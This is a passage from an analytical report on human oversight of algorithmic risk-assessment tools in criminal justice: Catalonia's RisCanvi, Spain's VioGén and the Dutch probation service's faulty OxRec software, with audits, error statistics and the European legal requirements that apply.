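About 100 of the 750 staff act as validators. According to Jordi Camps, a rehabilitation official in the justice department, they decide whether the answers their colleagues entered match the computed level. El País (2021) reports that the professional preparing a prisoner's report can change a level she considers unsuitable. A team then makes the final decision, and some of its members may have interviewed the prisoner. In principle, these checks are a form of validating oversight.

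Camps told AlgorithmWatch that the computed result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, reports changes in less than 5 per cent of cases and concludes that the tool runs with minimal human intervention. The two are consistent, since one counts matches and the other counts changes, and Camps and Eticas disagree only about what the figures mean.

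Neither source gives the number of cases behind its percentage or explains what counts as a case. The definition matters because one full assessment produces five levels. If staff changed 5 per cent of levels, and each change were independent, about 23 per cent of assessments would contain at least one change (1 − 0.95⁵). If they changed at least one level in only 5 per cent of assessments, they intervened far less often. Dribia also publishes a table of discrepancies, but it compares the recorded levels with the auditors' reconstruction of the formula, so it does not measure how often staff disagreed.

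No published count compares the levels staff changed with what the prisoners later did, so nobody can tell whether they changed the right ones.

### From the level to a decision on release

Prison authorities use RisCanvi to help decide on temporary leave, transfers and parole. Camps says that the risk level, whether low or high, does not determine who gets out. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied the tool for years, agrees that it makes no decisions by itself, but calls it the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole petition.

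The risk level therefore passes through both kinds of oversight. Prison staff validate it, and people who did not meet the prisoner during the assessment then use it. Courts review the classification decisions of the prisons' treatment boards, and Martínez Garay found that prosecutors in those proceedings tend to give high and medium levels a great deal of weight without considering how often they are wrong.

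Validation can make a risk level harder to challenge. Judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the author of the decision, so AlgorithmWatch expects that prisoners would find it very difficult to appeal against RisCanvi's output. Once a psychologist has confirmed a "high" level, the court sees it as a professional's assessment. Many prisoners never appeal at all. Eticas reports that they lack legal support and often do not know about the system or their own classification.

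### An audit from outside and an audit from inside

Eticas calls its work an adversarial audit. It interviewed prisoners and people working inside and outside the justice system, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors. It concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair, that the links between risk factors and risk levels looked arbitrary, and that many professionals who use the tool do not fully understand it. The justice department did not reply when Euronews (2024) asked about the findings.

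Interviews are a good way to find out whether a prisoner has heard of his score or a psychologist can explain it. They cannot establish how common a problem is unless the people interviewed are typical. Reverse engineering from public data also has limits, because an odd correlation may come from the formula, from how staff answer the items, or from the mix of people in prison.

The data company Dribia had the department's records of over 220,000 assessments of 44,605 prisoners between 2010 and 2021. It also saw the source code and rebuilt all ten formulas, two for each risk. To test the ratings for self-harm, violence in prison and breaches of sentence, it checked whether the records showed a matching incident in the next six months. For reoffending, it had only about 2,250 full assessments of people released in 2015, whom researchers had followed until 2020.

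The auditors used the AUC to measure how well the scores rank people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The full version reached 0.80 for self-harm, 0.75 for violence in prison, 0.68 for violent reoffending, 0.65 for general reoffending and 0.64 for breaking a sentence. Dribia considers these results comparable to those of tools used elsewhere, including COMPAS.

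The cut-offs placed most future reoffenders below the high-risk level. The full version rated only 28 per cent of those who went on to reoffend violently as high-risk, and the screening scale for broken sentences rated none of the people who broke one as high-risk. These figures count a medium rating as a miss. They also don't account for the rule that one high result in the screening triggers a full assessment, which will have identified some of the people whom a single scale missed.

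The audit describes RisCanvi's rate of false positives as low, while Martínez Garay finds many of them. Both are right, because they divide by different groups. Among people who did not reoffend violently, the full version rated about 10 per cent as high-risk. But nearly everyone belongs to that group. If 6.8 per cent of prisoners reoffend violently, the rate in the audit's data, then out of 1,000 people:

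- 68 reoffend violently, and 19 of them had a high rating.
- 932 do not, and 93 of them had a high rating.

So 93 of the 112 people rated high, or 83 per cent, would not reoffend violently. Newspapers have confused these percentages too. In older data, 77 per cent of prisoners who reoffended had been rated medium or high, but El País reported that 77 per cent of prisoners with those ratings had reoffended. More than four in five predictions of reoffending in that data were wrong.

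When a validator approves a "high" rating for violent reoffending, the person rated will therefore usually not commit a violent crime, even if every answer on the form is true. Martínez Garay thinks it is reasonable to use low ratings to relax a prisoner's regime, but not to let high ratings tighten it automatically.

Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the screening underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. Martínez Garay also found no harsher treatment of foreigners, but found unusually severe ratings for people with mental health problems, addictions or very little money. The audit's main bias tests did not cover those groups.

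Neither audit tested the human check. Eticas counted changes without establishing whether they were improvements, and Dribia examined only the algorithm's output. The government's auditors did find one weakness at data entry. RisCanvi's platform does not connect fully to the prison service's other databases, so the software cannot check the evidence staff enter against existing records, and a person has to notice any error, such as a wrong number of previous convictions.

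The department told Ara that the audit had confirmed a "robust predictive capacity". The auditors also recommended replacing the formulas, or at least reconsidering the cut-offs with experts, and in early 2025 the department was working on a recalibration.

### An experiment with RisCanvi's items

Between December 2020 and July 2021, researchers in Catalonia asked 609 people to predict violent reoffending from RisCanvi's items. They recruited 541 through an online platform. The other 68, who had relevant training, were data scientists, a few criminology students and 39 professionals recruited through the justice department. The researchers replaced RisCanvi's hand-picked weights with a machine-learning formula that used the same items and predicted slightly better.

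Each participant practised on three cases and then judged eleven more. For each case, they read 23 completed answers about a prisoner and estimated his risk. Most then saw the formula's estimate and could revise their own, while a control group did not see it.

| Participants | AUC of first estimate | AUC after seeing the formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Online, second round, risk shown as a probability | 0.58 | 0.67 |
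| Online, second round, risk shown relative to other prisoners | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Online, second round, control group | 0.65 | not shown |
| People with relevant training, average | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The formula's estimates made people more accurate, but probably by less than the table suggests. The control group, which worked without the estimates, did better than the other online participants did on their first guesses, perhaps because people who expected help put less effort into those guesses. Few of the differences were statistically significant. The formula alone scored 0.75 on these cases, and even trained people who had its help did not match that score.

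Trained participants did better than the online volunteers, but experience of prisons may not be the reason. Data scientists' first estimates were about as accurate as those of the criminologists and prison professionals. The first estimates of a separate group of 14 professionals were less accurate than those of the other trained participants, though the group is too small to conclude much from.

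The specialists in crime and prisons also revised their estimates most often, in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the online volunteers and 13 per cent for the data scientists. In their daily work, staff do not have to record an estimate before they see the computed level, so nobody can measure how much it influences them. A prison service could find out by asking validators to write down their own level before showing them RisCanvi's.

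Everyone in the experiment received the same completed answers, so it tested only the later of the two checkpoints. The prison professionals wished they could question the answers or find out what lay behind them. They said that a yes, a maybe or a no did not capture the reality of a prisoner's life.

### VioGén's questionnaire

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will again be violent towards his current or former partner. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. By July 2022, they had used it to complete over five million assessments.

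The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. A second form, with 37 indicators, tracks how the risk changes over time. The ministry's guide tells officers to let the woman tell her story, to ask open questions in her own words, and to work out the answers from what she says rather than read out the items like a survey.

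Officers have to interpret much of a woman's account to complete the VioGén form. Two policewomen told researchers that almost every item requires the officer's judgement, however carefully the guide defines it. One officer may describe a man's jealousy as exaggerated where another finds it normal. Officers may also disagree about whether a woman had sex willingly if she gave in because earlier refusals had led to screaming and insults. A woman may also be frightened, ashamed or in shock when she reports, and leave out things she would mention a week later.

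The VioGén guide encourages officers to compare the victim's account with other sources, such as neighbours, witnesses and medical reports, and officers must record which sources they used. VioGén therefore has a real checkpoint before the risk score, but the same officer interprets the answers and verifies them.

According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, the software then adds up the answers using fixed weights. The ministry keeps the weights secret. The result is one of five levels: unappreciated (the form detected no risk), low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with a standard set of police protection measures, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues explain, and a deadline for the next assessment. The deadline is 90 days for "unappreciated", 60 for "low", 30 for "medium" and 7 for "high".

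These deadlines make some errors last longer than others. If an officer ticks a threat that never happened and the level rises to high, the police will reassess the case within a week. If she misses a real threat and the level falls to unappreciated, they may not reassess it for three months.

### An override that only goes up

An officer who knows of something the form does not cover can raise the level. Eticas and other researchers describe this power but do not mention one to lower the level. The software has a similar bias towards caution. Since 2019, a second formula has used 13 of the indicators to estimate the risk of homicide. If that risk is high, the software automatically raises an "unappreciated" or "low" level to "medium" or "high".

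Eticas reports that VioGén officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases. According to a critical text in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, they raise it in the other 5 per cent. This rate looks the same as RisCanvi's, but it has a different meaning because VioGén officers can only raise the level. Officers who think the level is too high have to leave it unchanged, so the statistics count them as accepting it, along with those who think it is right.

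The ministry has good reason to prefer ratings that are too high, because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than leaving a woman without protection before an attack. Martínez Garay accepts this trade-off for police work, since protecting the woman barely restricts the man's rights. In a study of 7,147 new complaints, 79 per cent of the women who reported further violence within ten months had a rating of medium or higher, but only 17 per cent of the women with such a rating reported further violence. RisCanvi's cut-offs, by contrast, are set to give fewer people a high rating, so they miss most future reoffenders.

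Some of VioGén's apparent false alarms may have been correct predictions, because police protection can prevent the predicted attack. The same study compared protected women with 194 whose cases the police had closed despite some computed risk. The rate of repeat violence was 14 per cent with protection and 39 per cent without. The comparison is weak, because the researchers picked closed cases that the police had later reopened after a new complaint. It still illustrates why officers learn little from experience, since they cannot tell whether a "high" rating with no subsequent attack was wrong or the patrols worked.

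The one-way rule becomes harder to defend when a court uses the risk level, because the officer who produced the level could have raised it but not lowered it. A judge may consider the level when deciding whether to impose a restraining order or even to jail the accused man before trial. Martínez Garay found no sign that judges treat it as decisive, but warns that they may rely on it more in future.

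Errors in the other direction have had fatal consequences. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes the case of a woman it calls Itziar P., in which the man went on to kill after VioGén had rated the case low-risk. Several other low-risk cases have also ended in the deaths of women or children. Officers are allowed to correct such ratings, but they first have to suspect an error. Critics quoted in the report say that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some trust the result blindly. A killing after a low rating does not always prove that someone made a mistake, because homicides are so rare that any tool will miss some of them unless it rates a vast number of women as high-risk.

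The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme, known as VioGén 2, in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness. The levels, deadlines and acceptance rate above predate the overhaul and may no longer apply.

### When one official works at both checkpoints

An officer who has just spent an hour with a frightened woman knows far more than the 35 answers convey. If the result is "low", the officer can recall how the woman reacted when her phone rang and raise the level. This is the best argument for having the same person enter the answers and confirm the result, and VioGén's rules rely on it by letting officers act on circumstances the form leaves out. Nobody has published a comparison of the levels officers raised with those they left alone, however, so the benefit is plausible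 but unproven.

An officer who both enters the answers and confirms the result is badly placed to find her own mistakes. If she understood "he took my keys" as a quarrel about the car when the man had in fact locked the woman in, she will answer no to the item on controlling behaviour. When the risk level appears, she will check it against the same misunderstanding and find that it fits. This danger follows from giving one person both tasks, but no study of RisCanvi or VioGén has measured how often it happens. Researchers could measure it by having a second official interview the same person and complete the form without seeing the first official's answers.

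VioGén has a partial safeguard of this kind. A judge can ask forensic specialists for their own risk assessment, which is more thorough than the police one. They sometimes reach a different risk level, but the officer was not necessarily wrong, since a woman may be able to say more a few days later.

Some evidence points to another danger, that officials choose answers to reach a risk level they already favour. After the Catalan experiment, the researchers held group discussions with 13 participants, including six professionals who worked with the justice department. These professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a higher answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches the risk they consider appropriate. One added that some colleagues answer more punitively and others more protectively.

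Six people are too few to show how common this is, and they were describing their own habits in conversation, but their accounts are direct testimony from people who use RisCanvi. There is no similar testimony from VioGén officers, though they have a motive, because an officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it and could get the result she wants only by changing an answer.

Martin's form shows how compensation can hide an error. The duplicated conviction brings him to 7 points, in the high category. Suppose the officer feels that "high" is wrong for him. She could look for the reason and find the duplicate, or she could decide that he accepts responsibility after all and change his attitude rating from 1 to 0. That change would lower his score to 6 and give him the medium level he would have received with correct answers. But the form would then contain two false answers instead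 of one, and the statistics would show no override.

RisCanvi's 95 per cent agreement might therefore include cases where staff settled a disagreement while filling in the form. Castillo Ocaranza reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials, so one might expect officials to raise many of its risk levels. They may instead defer to it, or some may have already entered harsher answers. The published figures fit either explanation.

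A separate validator does not necessarily solve this problem. Camps describes the validators' task as deciding whether the answers match the level, and they will match if an official has adjusted them to produce that level. To detect this, the validator would have to compare individual answers with the prisoner's file, which the software cannot do for her.

The software could keep the first version of every answer and record any change made after the level appeared. A supervisor could use this log to decide which forms to reopen, and a cluster of late changes just below a cut-off would be a good place to start. The log would not show why an official changed an answer, because correcting a genuine mistake leaves the same record as adjusting an answer to suit her opinion. It would also miss adjustments made before the level appears by staff who know the form well enough to predict it.

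## OxRec: a fault that Dutch probation staff and courts did not detect

Dutch probation workers began using the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in 2018, and by 2023 they were completing it more than 43,500 times a year. Throughout that period, mistakes in the software meant that it never calculated risk as its developers intended, so workers could answer every question truthfully and still get a wrong score. In Catalonia, by contrast, some prison professionals admitted to adjusting answers so that RisCanvi would give the result they thought right.

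Inspectors from the Dutch justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found the mistakes when they read OxRec's code in 2025. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), which the inspectorate published in February 2026, describes them. Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands, and all three use OxRec, so "the probation service" here refers to all of them.

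### From thirteen answers to the courtroom

When a prosecutor asks for advice about a suspect, a probation worker talks to him and to people who know him, and looks up his judicial records. She completes the RISC, a structured questionnaire covering nine areas of his life, including earlier offences, housing, money, addiction and attitude. Then she answers OxRec's 13 multiple-choice questions about his sex, age, time in prison, present and earlier convictions for violence, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol use, drug use and mental health.

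The software displays the percentage chance of any new offence and of a violent offence, each within one year and within two years. The two-year figures determine the risk categories. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives the cut-offs.

| Chance within two years | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | under 30% | 30% to 49% | 50% or more |
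| Violent offence | under 10% | 10% to 29% | 30% or more |

The software copies the percentages and categories into the worker's report, then immediately prompts her to enter her own final judgement. She can adopt OxRec's category or give reasons for departing from it. In the report she recommends conditions such as treatment or a ban on alcohol, and OxRec's result goes in an appendix. The suspect, the prosecutor and the judge all receive it. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal justice ministry memo, such advice influences whether a suspect stays in custody before trial and what sentence he gets. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mention an OxRec result.

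The probation worker enters the data at an upstream checkpoint and gives her judgement at a downstream one. Both she and the judge practise informing oversight. She has to compare OxRec's category with her own opinion, but nobody asks her to check whether the software calculated it correctly, and she cannot change the figure in the appendix.

### How OxRec calculates a percentage

Seena Fazel and his colleagues at Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They derived its weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using Cox regression, a method that statisticians first used to estimate how long patients would survive. Each answer adds to a person's sum or subtracts from it. On the scale for violent offences, for example, drug abuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. In a standard Cox model, the sum s then gives the chance p of a new offence:

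p = 1 − S^(e^s)

S is the share of people with a sum of zero who do not reoffend within the period. Since e^0.4117 is about 1.5, drug abuse raises the rate of violent reoffending by about half, if all other answers stay the same.

Before adopting OxRec, the Dutch probation service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. Using the records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012, the developers found that OxRec greatly overestimated their risk. They corrected this by scaling down everyone's result in the same way, but kept the Swedish weights. OxRec also ranked Dutch people by risk less accurately than it ranked Swedish prisoners. Its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

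The Dutch version has one formula for prisoners and another for people who have not been in prison. Both formulas and all the weights are public, so unlike COMPAS, OxRec has no trade secret that prevents someone from repeating a calculation.

### Three defects in the software

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid compared the probation service's program with the published formulas and found three defects, all of them present since 2018:

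- The program had the two formulas the wrong way round. It used the prisoner formula for people who had not been in prison, which made their risk too high, and the other formula for prisoners, which made their risk too low.
- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
- It used the wrong weight for drug abuse when calculating the chance of any new offence. The published weight is 0.571, but the program had 0.512, so drug users' risk came out too low.

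The first two defects cancelled each other out for people with short prison terms. The program wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but it also wrongly applied the prisoner formula to non-prisoners, so people with short terms got the correct formula.

| Time in prison | Correct formula | Formula the program used | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Non-prisoner | Prisoner | Too high |
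| Under six months | Prisoner | Prisoner | None |
| Six months or more | Prisoner | Non-prisoner | Too low |

This makes the program awkward to repair. If a programmer corrected only the swap, people with short prison terms, who had been getting the right formula, would start to get the non-prisoner formula, which is wrong for them.

The wrong drug weight distorts scores less than the swap does. Under the standard Cox formula, a drug user whose chance of a new offence should be 40 per cent would get about 38 per cent. That changes his risk category only if he is very close to a cut-off.

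### Facts that staff had no way to enter

Two further problems came from how the probation service had adapted OxRec. The service left out the Swedish version's item on migration background to avoid discrimination, and the item on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test data did not record it.

The weights of OxRec's other items depend on migration background and severe mental illness, so removing either item properly requires recalculating all the weights. Instead, the program gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness. A probation worker may know that her client has psychoses, but she cannot enter this in OxRec, so his score comes out too low.

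Eleven of the 13 items also have different definitions from the original. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation workers also count volunteering and looking after children. American staff scoring the PSA must keep to the researchers' definitions, but Dutch workers who follow their instructions exactly give answers that do not quite fit the Swedish weights.

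### What the 21 per cent measures

To estimate how much the faults mattered, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's program did, with its three software defects and two missing items. It then compared the resulting risk categories.

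| Risk | Same category | Program's category too low | Program's category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

When predicting any new offence, the program put about 21 per cent of the combinations in a different category, usually a lower one. Its underestimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average and its overestimates by 6.2, and some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent offences were smaller, averaging about one point, because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less for those offences.

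These percentages count combinations of answers rather than people, and a rare combination counts as much as a common one. The share of real clients in the wrong category could therefore be higher or lower than 21 per cent. In a complete list of combinations, half include a severe mental illness, which is surely a much larger share than among real probation clients.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. OxRec has four answers for time in prison, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation used all four equally often, the swap made the risk too low for about three quarters of its simulated clients. That would fit the finding that OxRec underestimated the risk of a new offence in 75 per cent of combinations. But the service also uses OxRec for suspects and convicted people who have not been in prison, and the swap made their risk too high. If they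 outnumber people who spent six months or longer in prison, overestimates may have been much more common in practice than in the simulation.

In its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gave a higher figure, writing that the risk had been wrong in approximately a quarter of recommendations. Its full report does not contain this figure. The inspectorate may have rounded 21 per cent up, or it may have combined the two kinds of risk. At least one of the two risk categories would be wrong in 21 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how much the errors overlap, and in 26 per cent if the errors were independent (1 − 0.788 × 0.942). "Recommendations" is also the wrong word, because the inspectors did not recalculate any real ones.

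The member of parliament Struijs soon submitted written questions about the risk being wrong in a quarter of cases. State Secretary Van Bruggen, the junior minister responsible, replied in writing with the figures of 21 and 6 per cent (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

### How many decisions changed

Nobody knows how many recommendations or sentences a correct score would have changed. The inspectorate did not investigate how OxRec's results affected workers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. A client in the wrong risk category may have had a worker who disagreed with the category, or a judge who gave it no weight.

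Struijs asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the mistakes. Van Bruggen answered that the service could not establish this afterwards, because every recommendation rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. In another exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary said she knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance, because nobody had checked the cases for one.

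Researchers could compare groups of cases to see whether workers compensated for the faulty scores, although Van Bruggen is right that nobody can say what a particular worker would have written if she had seen "high" instead of "medium". The inspectors point out that the service could have used the data it has collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. Researchers could use the same data to recalculate the scores with the right formulas and drug weight, then check whether workers departed more often from the wrong categories than from the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in Allegheny County after a fault there that staff had partly corrected. The method would show whether human judgement had offset the swapped formulas, but not the effect of ignoring severe mental illness, because OxRec's answers do not record it.

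The figures published so far do not show how many wrong categories the workers corrected. In 2023 and 2024, workers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases and differed in 22 per cent, which is close to the 21 per cent of categories that were wrong in the simulation. But even if 21 per cent of real categories were wrong, the workers could have corrected nearly all of them or none.

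Jessica Westerik, who heads Reclassering Nederland, the largest of the three organisations, called the findings "very confrontational". DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but she thought it very unlikely. The swap was between prisoners and non-prisoners, not between convicted people and suspects, as the article describes it. A convicted man with a community sentence was therefore in the same group as a suspect awaiting trial at home.

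### What staff learned about OxRec

The probation service has always maintained that OxRec supports the worker's judgement and does not replace it. In the Algorithm Register, it writes that there is "always meaningful human intervention" and that research it commissioned found staff working as intended. It also argues, reasonably, that workers often never hear whether a client reoffended and so learn little from experience, and that a formula based on thousands of similar people can act as a "mirror" for their impressions.

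Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw several threats to that independence. OxRec is compulsory for every client, and a worker who disagrees with it has to explain why. Workers give their final judgement immediately after seeing the result, so they may stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Trainers told staff they could depart from the score, but a speaker in an internal training podcast said a worker's own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

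That comparison makes the tool look better than it should. An AUC of 0.68 is better than a coin toss, but the inspectorate classes it as limited. In the Catalan experiment, people with relevant training reached 0.64 before they saw the computer's estimate. The Dutch workers, who had met their clients, might have done better or worse than that, and the inspectors' account does not show that the workers were only guessing.

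The podcast also covered cases where OxRec put a client at low risk but the worker thought he was medium. The speaker suggested checking whether the percentage was only one or two points short of medium and adjusting her judgement to it. The program's average error for any new offence was about five points, so a gap of one or two points meant very little. With a correct program, the check would at least have drawn attention to borderline cases.

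The inspectors interviewed five probation workers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking and explaining, and could decide the matter when they were in doubt. Others said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from OxRec. Five people cannot represent the whole service, but in a larger study, researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the client's criminal history had the most influence on workers' final judgements. The researchers did not consider OxRec decisive for general risk, but it was the most important factor for violence.

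Staff also learned too little about how OxRec works to recognise when its result was unreliable. They could not see the weights, so they could not tell which answers had made a client "high risk". Better training would have helped with known limitations, such as the fact that OxRec does not account for psychosis. A worker who knew this could have treated a psychotic client's low score with suspicion and told the judge why. But training could not have warned staff about the swapped formulas, because the trainers did not know about them.

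The service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The inspectors found no mistakes in how the software calculates each tool's score. These tools add up whole points and show the points for each answer, so a worker can check the total in her head. Final judgements matched these tools in 82 per cent of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec, so showing the points does not make people more inclined to disagree.

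### Why the fault lasted

Suppose a man has spent a year in prison. The correct formula puts his chance of a new offence at 53 per cent, which is high, but the program uses the wrong formula and shows 45 per cent, which is medium. (These figures are invented.) The probation worker checks her 13 answers against his file and finds them all correct. Based on their conversation, a medium rating seems plausible to her. The judge finds nothing in her report that contradicts the rating.

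Everyone involved has done their job. The probation worker can check the answers against the file, and both she and the judge can consider whether the risk category fits the man. Neither has any reason to check whether the program applies the formula correctly. If the man reoffends, that won't expose the fault, because 45 out of every 100 people with his score are expected to reoffend.

A colleague's review would not have found the swap either, because the colleague would have read the same answers and the same 45 per cent. She might have noticed a misread file or a poorly argued recommendation, but she would have had to repeat the calculation to find the swap.

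Staff in Allegheny had a better chance of correcting their tool's errors, because they could look up the facts that its software had lost. OxRec's software lost no facts, and its scores were usually wrong by only a few points. The scores had been wrong from the first day, so staff never saw them suddenly change and could learn what a "normal" score looked like only from faulty ones.

Publishing the formula let outsiders criticise its contents. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood item could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that OxRec does not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The inspectorate objects that the service then took no steps in five years to measure or prevent discrimination from that item or the one on income. But nobody could discover the swap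 by reading the published formula, because the swap existed only in the service's code.

No single person or body in the probation service was responsible for using and maintaining the algorithms, so nobody had the job of finding such a mistake. Expertise was spread across the three organisations, people gave advice as questions came up, and the directors made the decisions. The inspectors found that the service ran too few software tests to detect the faults and did not periodically check OxRec's predictions.

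### Recalculating known cases

The most direct way to find the swap is to calculate the results for a few cases from the published formula and compare them with what the program displays. Someone with a spreadsheet could do this in an afternoon. The cases can be invented, because the calculation doesn't require knowing or judging a real client.

The tester has to choose the test cases with care. If she picked only a man who had spent three months in prison and did not use drugs, she would miss all three defects, because the first two cancel out for him and the third does not apply. She needs at least one client who has never been in prison, one who has served a short term and one who has served a long term, and some of them should be drug users. She should also compare unrounded figures, because a drug user with a 5 per cent chance of a new offence would get about 4.7 per cent from the faulty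 weight, and the screen would show 5 in both cases.

Such a test is a separate checkpoint because it verifies the software's calculation for all clients, while the upstream and downstream checkpoints on either side of that calculation each concern one client. Software verification has to happen before anyone uses the program, and the inspectorate recommends repeating it after every change. The tester should preferably work from the published study rather than the programmer's notes, which may contain the same mistake as the code.

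### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Periodic statistical validation could also have exposed the swap. Researchers would compare the scores of people assessed at least two years earlier with what those people went on to do. They would need to look at prisoners and non-prisoners separately, because the errors ran in opposite directions. In this invented example, the errors cancel out, so the overall result looks perfect.

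| Group | People | New offences predicted | New offences observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or more in prison | 100 | 40 | 46 |
| Never in prison | 100 | 36 | 30 |
| **Both groups** | **200** | **76** | **76** |

The researchers would also have to use the percentages that the program had displayed. If they applied the published formula to the clients' answers themselves, they would be testing the formula and would miss the faults in the code. The developers' test on Dutch data could not have found the swap either, because they ran it before the service began using OxRec.

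Recalculation tests only whether the program follows the formula, so a program can pass even if the formula is useless. Validation is needed to test whether the predictions come true, but it takes years and does not identify the cause when they do not. Researchers who found more new offences among Dutch prisoners than OxRec predicted might have blamed the old Swedish data, the changed definitions or the missing item for severe mental illness before checking the code. The probation service needed both checks, and recalculation should have come first because it takes much less work.

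### The pause and the plan to resume

The inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings in July 2025. It thought the logical step was to repair the program as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec if the repair took too long. The probation service replied that a suspension would cause serious operational problems. It corrected the swap in the autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have completed roughly 25,000 more assessments between the warning and the pause, though the swap did not affect those completed after the correction.

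Van Bruggen defended the delay to Parliament in her answers to Struijs. She said that the pause changed the daily work of many employees, who needed new working arrangements to keep their advice reliable. That explains why the service could not remove OxRec overnight, but it is a poor reason for leaving known errors in place. The service could at least have attached a warning to each result while it prepared the pause.

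During the pause, workers continue to assess risk with the RISC questionnaire, and colleagues check each other's advice. The plans appear in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to Parliament from Van Bruggen's predecessor, Rutte. The tools for sexual offences remain in use. The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, because it believes the score makes advice more efficient and consistent. The pause could help researchers test this belief by comparing advice written with and without OxRec, although other changes in the same period might affect the comparison.

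Before resuming, the service must verify the whole program. It will have to check whether people with short prison terms now get the right formula, because Rutte mentioned some earlier adjustments but described only the correction of the swap. He attributed the wrong categories in the simulation to software defects, but some came from the missing items. Even a program without defects would therefore produce some of these errors until the service restores those items or recalculates the weights.

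The service has also promised a protocol for evaluating each tool, and it will investigate whether the items on neighbourhood and income discriminate. It is examining whether EU law on artificial intelligence applies to OxRec. The inspectorate believes it does, with most duties starting in August 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) describes this as arguable but not certain. Van Bruggen told Parliament to expect a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

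## What European law requires at each checkpoint

Two European laws apply to OxRec whether or not it is an AI system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data in the European Union. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors, prisons and other authorities when they use personal data to prevent or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. The directive takes effect through national laws, which also determine whether it or the GDPR covers a probation service.

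The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and for the deployer, which uses it. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those that law enforcement authorities use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend.

### Accurate data before the score

Both data-protection laws require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and let people demand the correction of a false entry. Martin could use this right to demand correction of the duplicated conviction on his form. Glenn Rodríguez, who could not get a wrong answer on his COMPAS form changed in New York, would have had a legal claim in Europe.

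Neither law specifies what must then happen to the score. But a risk score is personal data, so a probation service that corrected Martin's conviction but kept the old "high" score on file would arguably still hold inaccurate data about him. The directive also requires an authority that has passed on incorrect data to notify the recipient without delay, so the service should tell the judge who received the wrong category about the mistake.

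The right to correction is much weaker for judgements. Article 7 of the directive requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. According to the directive's preamble, accuracy in court proceedings concerns whether someone made a statement, not whether the statement is true. By that logic, Martin could seek a correction if the form misreported the officer's rating of his attitude, but not if he simply thinks she misjudged him. The form records the rating and the number of convictions separately, but his total of 7 points combines them.

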